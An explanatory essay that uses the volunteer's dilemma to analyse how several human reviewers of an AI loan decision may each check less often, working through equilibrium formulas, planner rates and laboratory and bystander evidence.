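# The volunteer's dilemma among reviewers of AI decisions, and the probability that nobody checks

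## Several people asked to check one AI decision

In a volunteer's dilemma, one person's effort is enough to get something the whole group wants, but each member would rather someone else made the effort. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, set it out as a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. The dilemma arises in reviewing AI decisions whenever an organisation lets several people examine the same decision and one examination would be enough. Each reviewer then has a reason to leave the work to the others, so extra reviewers may add less protection than they seem to, or even reduce it.

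Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan because it finds that the applicant has no income. He has just left his job with a severance payment large enough to live on until his pension starts in ten months, and anyone who reads his file will see the payment. Three employees can open the file before the refusal letter goes out, and any one of them can stop it. They work from the same queue and cannot see whether a colleague has already looked.

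The bank is invented, but *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a German bank adviser who had recently dealt with a similar applicant. The lenders in that study used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and the software showed staff a green, yellow or red light. A yellow light sent the file to a risk analyst, who was responsible for deciding. The three employees in the example have no such division of labour.

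A check here means actually examining the decision, which takes time and effort. Signing an unread file does not count. European law makes a similar distinction. According to Züger and colleagues, the European Court of Justice has held that a lending decision can count as automated even when a human takes part, if that human "draws strongly" on the system's output.

### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

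The usual argument for a second and third reviewer is that they make a refusal less likely to go out unchecked. Suppose each employee checks 75% of files. With one employee, 25% of refusals go out unchecked. With three who skip files independently, a refusal goes out unchecked only if all three skip it, which has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. In general, if each of n reviewers independently checks with probability p (the checking rate), the probability that nobody checks is (1 − p)^n.

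| Reviewers | Refusals that nobody checks, if each reviewer checks 75% | Checking rate at which the group only matches one reviewer at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 24% |

Engineers do the same calculation for backup pumps, and it works well as long as the pumps fail independently. Colleagues are less likely to meet that condition. If all three reviewers skip the same quarter of the files, such as those that arrive on Friday afternoon, 25% go unchecked, the same as with one reviewer.

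The more serious problem is with the 75%. Unlike a pump, which doesn't run less because there is another pump beside it, an employee might check less often when others are also asked to check. The middle column of the table holds p fixed as n grows, which assumes that people check as often in a group as they would alone.

One reason to doubt this is that most of an employee's checks would duplicate a colleague's. If she believes that her two colleagues each check 75% of the time, she can expect both to skip a given file with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or one time in sixteen. In that case she is pivotal, meaning that her check matters because nobody else has made one. In the other fifteen, she spends ten minutes on a file that a colleague has covered. She may well start to skip more files, and her colleagues, who can reason the same way, may do the same.

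Adding reviewers can still help even if each one checks less often. As the right-hand column shows, three reviewers are more likely than one to leave a decision unchecked only if each reviewer's checking rate drops from 75% to below 37%. Determining whether rates drop that far requires an account of how people respond to each other, and some evidence, as well as multiplication.

### Free riding, games and equilibrium

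Free riding means enjoying a good that others produce without contributing to it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but that among a thousand people each "would lay the whole burden on others" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Free Rider Problem*). In many free rider problems, not contributing is the better choice whatever everyone else does. For example, one person's contribution to a police force that millions of people fund makes no noticeable difference to the policing.

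Each of the three employees, by contrast, would want to check the file if she knew that both colleagues had skipped it, provided that she minds a wrong refusal more than losing ten minutes. If she knew that a colleague had checked it, she would rather skip it. Neither choice is always best, and Diekmann treats this as what separates the volunteer's dilemma from other social traps.

Her best choice and theirs therefore depend on each other, which makes the situation a game in the technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock need only consider its mass, the slope and the likely damage to their foot, but a person may see the kick coming and step aside. The calculation with the fixed 75% assumes that reviewers, like the rock, don't respond to what they expect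 others to do.

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and what each player gains or loses under every combination of actions. Here the players are the employees, and each can check or skip. Their gains and losses depend on what an employee gives up by checking and on the stake, which is what an employee personally gains when somebody checks rather than nobody. The stake may be money, or it may be relief at not having wronged an applicant or not having to explain the refusal to a manager later.

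The employees also choose simultaneously, which means that each decides without knowing what the others did, even if one decides at nine in the morning and another at four in the afternoon. A shared log of opened files would make it a different game, because later employees could see whether someone had already opened the file.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only her own. If all three employees check every file, they are not in equilibrium, because any one of them could stop and each file would still get two checks. Nobody checking is not an equilibrium either, because an employee whose stake outweighs the effort of checking would gain by starting. But if one employee checks everything and the other two check nothing, none of them would gain by changing only her own choice, so the arrangement can last, however unfair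 it is. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), describes an equilibrium as a steady state in which people have learned from experience how the others behave and, knowing this, do not want to behave differently.

Three similar colleagues who have never discussed the queue have no obvious way to settle which of them will do all the work. Each may instead check some files and skip others, following a rule such as "check with probability 40%", which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Osborne introduces the idea with Matching Pennies, in which two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any lean towards heads or tails, so the only steady state is for both players to show heads half the time. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, players use mixed strategies and none of them would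 gain by changing strategy alone.

Few people decide at random whether to check a file, and the theory does not require them to. A 40% probability of checking can mean that each person checks on 40% of occasions. It can also mean that 40% of potential colleagues always check and the other 60% never do, and that a reviewer cannot tell which type her colleague is. In both cases she faces a 40% chance that her colleague checks, so her own calculation is the same.

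The two readings can have very different consequences for the bank. If three reviewers each independently have a 40% chance of checking any given file, about 22% of files (0.6³) will go unchecked, scattered through the week. If the bank instead draws fixed teams of three from a population in which 40% of people always check and the rest never do, about 22% of the teams will have no checker. Every week, those teams will leave all their files unchecked, and all the unchecked files will come from them.

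### Whether each person checks, whether anybody does, and whether it helps

There are three separate questions about a group of reviewers: whether each one checks less often than they would alone, whether anybody checks, and whether the check finds the error. The answers can differ, though the questions are easy to confuse.

An employee can open a file and still miss the error. Suppose a check reveals an existing error 60% of the time. An employee who checks 75% of files then catches 45% of the wrong refusals. Three such employees, if their successes are independent, miss 0.55³, or 17%, which is about ten times the share of files that nobody opened. If they would all overlook the same errors during a check, the three together miss 41%. Both figures generously assume that employees check just as often when others are also asked to check.

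An experiment with professionals suggests that checking an AI decision may achieve little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. About a third chose unaided. Another third received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system, which took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a fair one, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had. Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Free riding cannot explain this, because nobody had a colleague to leave the choice to. Pay may explain part of it, because participants earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and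 the discriminatory system was the more accurate predictor.

The best-known evidence on whether people hold back in groups comes from emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them appeared to have an epileptic seizure. Of the 13 students who thought that they alone could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of the 26 who believed that one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who believed that four others were. The samples were small, but the drop is steep. Psychologists call this tendency to act less often in a group than alone the bystander effect. Students who believed that others were listening said afterwards that this had made no difference to them, so a bank might never learn of the problem by asking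 its reviewers.

Those percentages describe one bystander, but the victim needs only one helper. Darley and Latané therefore calculated his chance of help separately, using the formula 1 − (1 − P)^n, which subtracts the probability that nobody acts, as calculated for the reviewers, from 1. A lone bystander gave him an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure. The formula gives 86% for two bystanders at 62% each and 84% for five at 31% each, so his chance hardly changed even though each person's rate fell by almost two-thirds. Help did come later with five bystanders. After 45 seconds his chance was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. These groups are hypothetical, since every student sat alone with a tape, and psychologists have since disputed whether real groups do worse than lone bystanders.

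*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment designed around this distinction. Seven people each held £10 and could give some of it to an eighth, who had nothing. In one version, a random draw picked the person whose decision would count. In the other, a single giver was enough, and if several people gave, a draw picked one gift. The share of people who gave was 44% in the first version and 33% in the second, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Yet the recipient was more likely to receive something in the second version, and the expected amount was higher. This may be less reassuring for employers of reviewers, because givers whose gifts weren't drawn kept the whole £10, whereas a reviewer whose check turns out to be unnecessary has still spent the ten minutes.

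Psychologists have proposed that people hold back because responsibility and blame feel lighter when shared, because they fear looking foolish in front of an audience, and because they take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. The last reason cannot have affected Darley and Latané's students, who had no way of knowing what anyone else was doing. Osborne argues that the game can explain why people hold back without any of these reasons. In the game, each person wants the emergency reported but would prefer that somebody else report it, and neither the burden of acting nor the stake changes with group size. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same mixed strategy, each person is less likely to act as the group grows, and the probability that nobody acts rises.

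Diekmann connected his game with Darley and Latané's experiment from the start, but his prediction goes further than their results. Although each student was less likely to help in a larger group, the victim's chance of eventually getting help stayed about the same. In the game, that chance falls as the group grows.

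## The volunteer's dilemma and its equilibrium, worked out

That prediction follows from a few lines of algebra. In Diekmann's game, n identical players choose simultaneously whether to act. If several act, each bears the full cost, and nobody gains more than if only one had acted.

For reviewers, acting means checking a file. Each reviewer gains her stake, b, if at least one person in the group checks, and checking costs her c. In the game, b is greater than c, so a reviewer with no colleagues would check. The payoffs below follow the layout in Raub (2022), *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*.

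| | No colleague checks | At least one colleague checks |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | b − c | b − c |
| She skips | 0 | b |

Suppose a check takes a reviewer 10 minutes, and having somebody look at the file is worth 40 minutes of her time, averaged over all files, including those on which the AI system made no mistake. If she checks, she gains 30 minutes on balance, whatever her colleagues do. If she skips the check, she gains 40 minutes if a colleague checks and nothing otherwise. Her cost ratio r, or c/b, is 0.25.

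Checking is the cautious choice because it gains the reviewer at least 30 minutes, while skipping may gain them nothing. Game theorists call the choice with the best worst outcome the maximin strategy. A reviewer who always follows it will often waste ten minutes on a file that a colleague has checked.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a commuter who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to phone the authorities, knowing that many other drivers could do so. One call is enough, however many drivers pass. The game puts larger groups at a disadvantage, even though the cost of the call stays the same while more people benefit from it.

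### The checking rate in equilibrium

Identical reviewers who cannot communicate have no basis for taking different roles. The obvious place to start is therefore an equilibrium in which they all check with the same probability p. Take any one of the n reviewers:

1. If she checks, she gets b − c for certain.
2. If she skips, she gets b unless all n − 1 colleagues skip too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Her expected payoff is therefore b − b(1 − p)^(n−1).
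3. She will check some files and skip others only if these two payoffs are equal, since otherwise she would do better to choose the higher one every time. Setting them equal and cancelling b gives c = b(1 − p)^(n−1).
4. Dividing both sides by b gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = r.
5. Solving for p gives the equilibrium checking rate, p = 1 − r^(1/(n−1)).
6. The no-check probability is (1 − p)^n, which equals r^(n/(n−1)).

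The left side of the equation in step 3 is the cost of a check. The right side is the reviewer's stake multiplied by the probability that she is pivotal, which is what a check is worth to her on average. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) uses the same condition for a wider family of games.

Only one value of p satisfies it. If her colleagues never checked, she would always be pivotal and a check would be worth b, which is more than c. As p rises, the value of a check falls steadily, reaching zero when her colleagues always check and she is never pivotal. It therefore equals c exactly once.

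The formula does not cover a group of one. A lone reviewer compares b − c with zero and checks every file.

With a cost ratio of 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Reviewers (n) | Checking rate (p) | Probability that a given reviewer's colleagues all skip | No-check probability | Expected number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
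| 5 | 0.29 | 25% | 17.7% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 25% | 21.4% | 1.43 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |

Each reviewer predictably checks less often in a larger group. It is less obvious why the chance that nobody checks should also rise, since the additional reviewers could have made up for each one checking less.

A file goes unchecked only if a reviewer and all of her colleagues skip it. In equilibrium, the probability that all of her colleagues skip it is r, here 25%, whatever the size of the group. If that probability were lower, a check would be worth less than ten minutes to her and she would stop checking. If it were higher, she would check every file. Her own probability of skipping rises with the size of the group, from 25% in a pair to 86% in a group of ten. The probability that nobody checks is therefore 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.3%, for the pair and 0.25 × 0.86, or about 21%,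 for the group of ten.

The same condition determines how much reviewers cut back when a third joins a pair. If all three still checked 75% of the time, as the pair did, each would be pivotal only one time in sixteen, and a ten-minute check would be worth two and a half minutes. Reviewers cut back until a check is worth ten minutes again, which requires each to be pivotal 25% of the time (0.25 × 40 = 10). With three reviewers, that happens when each checks 50% of the time, because the other two then both skip the check 25% of the time.

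The earlier calculation, with a fixed checking rate of 75%, gave a 1.6% probability that none of three reviewers checks. In equilibrium the probability is 12.5%, eight times as high. It is also higher than the 0% for a lone reviewer, but that figure assumes that everybody would check if they were alone, which is too generous to many real workplaces.

*The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the same algebra to animals that see a predator approaching. An alarm call protects the whole group by spoiling the ambush, but it may draw the predator's attention to the caller. Archetti finds that, with a cost ratio of 0.3, nobody gives the alarm 9% of the time in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty. Most of the increase comes from the first few additional animals, as it does with reviewers.

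Both sets of figures level off at the cost ratio, which limits the harm extra reviewers can do. Since the no-check probability is r times another probability, it can never exceed r. If reviewers cared about each file a hundred times as much as they minded the effort of checking it, at most 1% of files would go unchecked, even with hundreds of reviewers. The prediction is alarming only where the stake is not much larger than the cost, which may well be the case for a reviewer who bears little of the harm from a wrong refusal.

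The formula can be roughly compared with the results of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. In pairs, 62% of students went for help, which would be the equilibrium rate if the cost ratio were 0.38. At that ratio, the formula predicts that each person in a group of five helps with probability 21%, and that nobody helps with probability 30%. The observed individual rate was 31%, which implies a probability of about 16% that nobody helps. The game correctly predicts that individuals help less often in the larger group, but it overstates the drop. The larger condition had only 13 students, too few to measure the gap precisely.

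### How many checks the group makes

The expected number of checks is n multiplied by p. With a cost ratio of 0.25, it is 1.5 in groups of two and three, then falls toward 1.39 as the group grows. The limit is −ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm. In a very large group, each reviewer has a tiny chance of checking, and the number of checks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events. With an average of 1.39 checks, the probability of none is e^(−1.39), or 25%.

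So a group of ten puts in nearly as much effort as a pair and leaves more than three times as many files unchecked. The larger group spreads its checks less evenly, with two or three people opening some files and nobody opening others.

The average number of checks does not fall with group size at every cost ratio. With r = 0.01, a pair makes 1.98 checks per file on average, a group of ten makes 4.0, and the average approaches 4.6 as the group grows. The probability that nobody checks still rises, from 0.01% in a pair towards 1% in very large groups. Nöldeke and Peña show that the expected number of contributors in sufficiently large groups rises with group size only if the cost is low enough. In the volunteer's dilemma, the threshold for large groups is a cost ratio of e^(−2), or about 0.14.

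Palfrey and Rosenthal were also working on games like this in the early 1980s. Their 1984 paper, *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studies groups in which a good requires a certain number of fixed contributions. They had submitted it by January 1983, two years before Diekmann's paper appeared. The volunteer's dilemma is their no-refund game when one contribution is enough, but Diekmann gave it the name and form that later researchers have used.

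Palfrey and Rosenthal also reported that mixed-strategy equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. In the volunteer's dilemma, each reviewer's probability of checking does shrink towards zero, but three-quarters of files still get at least one check in the limit, because a very large number of reviewers each have a very small chance of checking.

### Why extra reviewers bring the players no gain

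In equilibrium, reviewers do not benefit from having extra colleagues, even though each reviewer does less work. A reviewer who mixes is indifferent between checking and skipping, so her expected payoff is b − c, the same as if she always checked, regardless of group size.

With the figures used so far, her expected payoff is 30 minutes per file whatever the size of the group, because the time she saves by checking less often in a larger group equals what she loses from more files going unchecked. In a pair, somebody checks 93.75% of files, which is worth 37.5 minutes per file to her, and her own checks take an average of 7.5 minutes per file. In a group of ten, her checks take only 1.4 minutes per file, but somebody checks just 78.6% of files, which is worth 31.4 minutes per file.

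Diekmann regarded the equilibrium payoff as very low, since a player can get as much by following the cautious maximin strategy, which for a reviewer means checking every file.

The loan applicant is not one of the players, and he does become worse off as reviewers are added. A lone reviewer is certain to read his file, but with ten reviewers there is a 21% chance that nobody does. The reviewers' expected payoffs are the same in both cases, so they have no reason of their own to complain about sharing the queue with many others.

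A higher stake makes the group more reliable. Doubling the stake to 80 minutes in a group of five halves the cost ratio and cuts the no-check probability from 17.7% to 7.4%. Archetti points out in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* that if the stake rises because the damage from nobody acting gets worse, the players' expected payoff does not fall, since they can still secure the payoff of someone who always acts. He calls the deliberate use of this effect brinkmanship. In a bank it might mean penalising the whole team whenever a file goes out unread. In equilibrium the threat would not lower the team's average payoff, because they would check more often. But the bank would need a way to tell whether a file had been read, and a signature does not show that.

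These results assume that a check costs the same however many people make one. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost falls steeply as more people volunteer, and a larger group can then be more likely to succeed.

### Equilibria in which one person checks

One reviewer checking every file while the others check none is also an equilibrium, and there are n of these, one for each possible checker. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) gives a short proof that they are the only equilibria in which nobody randomises. The proof is for a version in which volunteers share the cost, but the same reasoning applies here.

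In these equilibria with three reviewers, the one who checks gets a payoff of 30 minutes and her two colleagues get 40 each. When all three check half the files, each gets 30. So the reviewer who checks every file is no worse off than under the common rate, the other two are better off, and no file goes unchecked. Raub notes that these equilibria are also efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one player without hurting another.

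The game has n equilibria in which exactly one reviewer checks, and each reviewer prefers those in which someone else does it. A group may therefore fail to settle on one. If three strangers each act on the equilibrium they like best, all three skip and nobody reads the file, but if each fears that the others will skip, all three check. With two players, the game is the same as chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Even if both drivers know that exactly one of them should swerve, neither knows whether to do it.

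Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, observes that players usually cannot reach the one-volunteer equilibria without coordination. He also gives a theoretical reason for setting these equilibria aside, which is that some theories of how players settle on an equilibrium require the result to stay the same if the players swap names. If Anna and Ben are identical, swapping their names turns the equilibrium in which only Anna checks into the one in which only Ben checks, so the only equilibrium that meets the requirement is the one in which both check at the same rate.

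The requirement makes sense for strangers who meet once, but it is much less convincing for three colleagues who have shared an office for two years. They differ in ways that everyone knows, such as who arrives first or who used to work in pensions, and any of these differences could settle who checks. They can also talk, and Diekmann concluded in 1985 that the question of a rational strategy has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely.

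Some animals coordinate without explicit agreement. According to Archetti, Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups, take turns watching for predators, with little overlap. Their non-breeding helpers are natural candidates for the job. Arabian babblers also have sentinels, but group members differ very little in how often they call. A clear difference in rank or cost therefore does not seem necessary. Stable membership probably matters more, since it gives the animals time to settle into a pattern.

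Taking turns would suit reviewers as well. If three reviewers each checked every third file, each would spend an average of 3.3 minutes per file and get 36.7 minutes instead of 30. They might still disagree about who goes first because, as Raub points out, players who value the present more than the future would each prefer a later turn.

Other equilibria lie between these extremes. Suppose ten people have access to the queue, but everybody knows that eight of them never look at it. The remaining two can each check 75% of files, as they would if they were the only reviewers. The other eight have no reason to start, because there are only 6.3% of files that neither active reviewer checks, and a check would be worth just 2.5 minutes to an outsider. When all ten check at the same rate, nobody checks 21.4% of files. A large group may therefore perform much better than the formula predicts if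 everyone understands that most of its members are passive.

### The rate that a planner would choose

Suppose a planner cannot name a checker and can only tell every reviewer to check with the same probability p. She chooses p to maximize each reviewer's expected payoff, b − b(1 − p)^n − pc. Raising p increases this payoff until the extra benefit, nb(1 − p)^(n−1), falls to the extra cost, c.

The planner's condition differs from the equilibrium condition only in the factor n, because the planner counts what a pivotal check is worth to all n reviewers, not just to the one deciding. The best common rate is therefore p = 1 − (r/n)^(1/(n−1)), which is higher than the equilibrium rate in any group of two or more.

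| Reviewers | Best common checking rate | No-check probability at that rate | Expected payoff at that rate (minutes) | Expected payoff if a lottery picks one checker (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.6% | 30.6 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.4% | 31.9 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 53% | 2.4% | 33.8 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 1.7% | 36.0 | 39.0 |

At the planner's rate, each reviewer benefits from extra colleagues, and the probability that nobody checks stays below 3%. The equilibrium therefore does worse because reviewers ignore what their checks are worth to one another. Choosing independently is also wasteful, because even at the best common rate, several people sometimes check the same file while nobody checks another. A lottery that picks one checker avoids both kinds of waste, so its payoffs are higher in every row. But it requires something outside the game, since all the reviewers must see the result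 and act on it.

Diekmann considered whether rational players might adopt the planner's rate without instruction, an idea he took from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. The argument is that if identical people reason identically, each should expect the others to choose the same rate she does, and should therefore pick the rate that is best when everyone uses it. But this rate is not an equilibrium. If a reviewer expects her two colleagues to check 71% of files each, she gets 36.7 minutes by never checking and 31.9 by also checking 71%. Under superrationality, she should pass up that gain because if she took it, so would they. Most game theorists would not accept this, since her choice has no effect on theirs.

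Archetti's work on relatives shows how the planner's rate could arise naturally. Because relatives share genes, evolution favours animals that protect them, so an animal's effective stake includes part of what its relatives stand to lose. Archetti finds that the cost ratio in the equilibrium formula is then divided by 1 + R(n − 1), where R is the average relatedness of the group. The formula gives the ordinary equilibrium for unrelated animals (R = 0) and exactly the planner's rate for clones (R = 1), where the divisor is n.

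With siblings (R = 0.5) and a cost ratio of 0.25, the probability that nobody checks rises from 2.8% in a pair to 4.5% in a group of five, then falls to 3.2% in a group of ten. Reviewers who cared half as much about their colleagues' stakes as about their own would behave in the same way, so a modest amount of loyalty could remove most of the problem. That loyalty would have to involve concern about what a colleague loses when a file goes unread, rather than sympathy for the colleague's workload.

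The planner in this calculation considers only the reviewers. One who also counted the harm to applicants would want a higher rate still.

Given these results, Raub would reserve the word "cooperation" for checking at the planner's rate, although researchers have usually called volunteering cooperation and not volunteering defection. If all the reviewers check every file, each gets 30 minutes, no more than in the mixed equilibrium, and most of their work is duplication. A manager who urges everyone to check everything is therefore asking for an outcome that wastes the staff's effort and that each reviewer has reason to abandon.

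### Whether reviewers would really mix in these proportions

The best-known objection to the mixed-strategy equilibrium is that players have no reason to choose their equilibrium probabilities. If her two colleagues each check half the files, a reviewer expects to lose 30 minutes whether she checks all of them, none of them or every fifth one. Diekmann's derivation shows that a player's expected payoff at equilibrium does not depend on her own probability of acting. The reviewer therefore has no more reason to choose 50% than any other rate, but if she chooses another, her colleagues' rates are no longer best replies to hers. The equilibrium seems to depend on each person happening to choose the rate that keeps the others indifferent.

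Raub describes a theory by John Harsanyi on which players should abandon an equilibrium for their maximin strategies when the equilibrium offers them no more than those strategies guarantee. In the volunteer's dilemma, this means that everybody checks. The players' expected payoffs are the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but the difference matters greatly to the applicant, because the probability that nobody checks in a group of ten is zero on Harsanyi's theory and 21% in the mixed equilibrium. However, a reviewer who expected her colleagues to follow the theory would stop checking at once.

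Most defenders of the mixed equilibrium argue that nobody needs to randomise. Harsanyi gave one such defence in 1973, which game theorists call purification. Suppose each of three reviewers needs between 9 and 11 minutes to check a file, with every value equally likely. The time varies from file to file, depending on how tired she is or what else she has to do, and only she knows it. Each reviewer then follows the simple rule of checking the file if it would take less than ten minutes and skipping it otherwise.

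Under this rule each reviewer checks half the time, so each is pivotal on a quarter of files and a check is worth ten minutes to her. She strictly prefers to check on a day when it would take her 9.5 minutes, and to skip when it would take 10.5. Her colleagues cannot see how busy she is, so to them she looks like someone who checks with probability 50%, though she never chooses at random. The argument would still work if the range were only a few seconds either side of ten minutes. Nöldeke and Peña cite a later proof by Kalandrakis that extends Harsanyi's approach to this family of games.

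A second defence uses the reading in which some people always check and others never do, and adds a reason why their shares stay in balance. Archetti describes volunteers and cheaters who coexist in stable proportions. Suppose that a large organisation draws teams of three at random and that 40% of its staff are checkers. A person's two colleagues are then both non-checkers 36% of the time, so a check is worth 14.4 minutes and takes ten. Checkers do better than non-checkers, so some non-checkers will presumably notice and switch. If 60% are checkers, a check is worth only 6.4 minutes, and the incentive is to stop checking. The share settles at 50%, although nobody aims for it.

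This stability depends on the population being large. Konrad and Morath's *The Volunteers' Dilemma in Finite Populations* compares pairs of strategies in finite populations and finds that the one with the lower probability of volunteering has the advantage. Populations whose members are more willing to volunteer can still arise over the long run, and they are more common when groups are small and the benefits of volunteering are large.

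Both defences explain why the equilibrium might persist once people have reached it, but they explain less about how reviewers would reach it. Learning may be harder in a review queue than in most settings, because an employee can estimate how often her colleagues check only if she sees the results. When all three skip a file, the letter goes out and nothing happens, at least until the applicant complains, so she may not realise for a long time that her colleagues have stopped checking the files she skips.

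Nöldeke and Peña also assume that players cannot tell one another's roles apart, and acknowledge that this fails when group members interact repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. The mixed equilibrium therefore suits large, changing pools of strangers better than small, permanent teams.

When players' costs differ, the condition that makes them indifferent implies that the player with the lowest cost volunteers least often. Diekmann called this result very paradoxical and doubted that real people would behave that way. He also pointed out that the theory can be tested without observing individuals randomise, because the equilibrium implies a specific proportion of volunteers in groups of a given size, and an experimenter can count them.

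## Laboratory groups playing the game for money

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, counted volunteers in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people. Every player received 1 if anyone in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2, so the stake was 0.8 and the cost ratio 0.25, the same as for the ten-minute check. Players made the decision 20 times each, so they could learn how often others volunteered.

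Players volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium implies. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the prediction that they would become more common.

The table below compares the equilibrium volunteer rates with those from a model the researchers fitted to the players' choices. Bland later re-estimated that model in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer’s Dilemma* and got almost identical rates. The last column is the probability that nobody volunteers if players choose independently at the fitted rate.

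| Players | Equilibrium volunteer rate | Fitted volunteer rate | No volunteer, in equilibrium | No volunteer, at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22.0% | 7.2% |

In groups of six or more, the fitted volunteering rate is only seven or eight percentage points above the equilibrium rate. This difference compounds across members, so in a group of twelve the probability that nobody volunteers is 7% instead of the 22% expected in equilibrium. In pairs, people volunteer less often than in equilibrium, so pairs end up with no volunteer more often.

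### Choosing the better option most of the time

The fitted model is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In an ordinary equilibrium, a player who stands to gain even slightly more from one option always chooses it. In a quantal response equilibrium, she chooses the better option more often than the worse one, and does so more reliably as the difference in payoff grows.

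For a reviewer, the model works as follows:

1. Checking rather than skipping gains her b(1 − p)^(n−1) − c on average, which is her stake multiplied by the probability that she is pivotal, minus the cost.
2. Something random, such as her mood or a miscalculation, also makes each option look better or worse than it is. She checks if the gain outweighs the random part.
3. Under the usual assumption about how the random parts vary, known as the logit form, she checks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gain/μ)). Here μ measures the amount of noise, in the same units as b and c.
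4. Her colleagues behave in the same way, so the p in her calculation must equal the probability that comes out of it.

Together these steps give

p = 1/(1 + exp(−[b(1 − p)^(n−1) − c]/μ)).

Since p appears on both sides of the equation, a computer has to find the solution numerically. There is only one solution, because the gain from checking falls as p rises. It approaches the ordinary equilibrium as μ approaches zero. When μ is very large, reviewers ignore the payoffs and check half the time.

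Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, write that the noise may come from people making mistakes or from people responding sensibly to feelings and circumstances that the experimenter cannot see. Harsanyi's reviewers fit the second explanation, with very little noise, because each knew privately whether a file would take nine minutes or eleven.

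The formula also explains why large groups do better than the ordinary equilibrium implies. In a very large group, one reviewer's check almost never changes the outcome, so checking is close to a pure loss. But that loss never exceeds c, however large the group, and people who sometimes choose the worse option will sometimes accept it. Their checking rate cannot fall below 1/(1 + exp(c/μ)), which is 7.6% when b = 1, c = 0.25 and μ = 0.1. If each of 50 reviewers checks at least 7.6% of the time, the probability that nobody checks is at most 0.924^50, or about 2%, compared with 24% in the ordinary equilibrium.

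Solving the formula for two levels of noise, with the same b and c, gives these no-check probabilities:

| Reviewers | No noise | Low noise (μ = 0.02) | Higher noise (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 24.3% | 17.7% | 1.2% |

Noise moves each reviewer's checking rate towards 50%. It lowers the rate in pairs, where the equilibrium rate is 75%, and raises it in groups of more than three, where the equilibrium rate is below 50%. In groups of three, the equilibrium rate is already 50%, so noise doesn't change it.

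Goeree and Holt prove that with any amount of noise, the probability that nobody volunteers approaches zero as the group grows without limit. In groups of realistic size, the amount of noise matters a great deal. At the low noise level in the table, the probability that nobody checks rises until the group has about 15 members, then falls so slowly that it is still much higher with 50 reviewers than with two. The noise that Goeree and colleagues estimated in their laboratory corresponds to about 0.11 on this scale, slightly more than the level in the last column.

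Even there, a lone reviewer is by far the most reliable. Her choice always decides whether the file is checked, so she would lose 0.75 by skipping, and she makes that mistake only about once in 1,800 files. It would take roughly 95 reviewers at the same noise level to match her. The laboratory result reverses the prediction for large groups compared with smaller ones, but it is no reason to prefer a group to one person who would check if left alone. *When Are Groups Less Moral Than Individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) considers what happens when some people would not check even if left alone.

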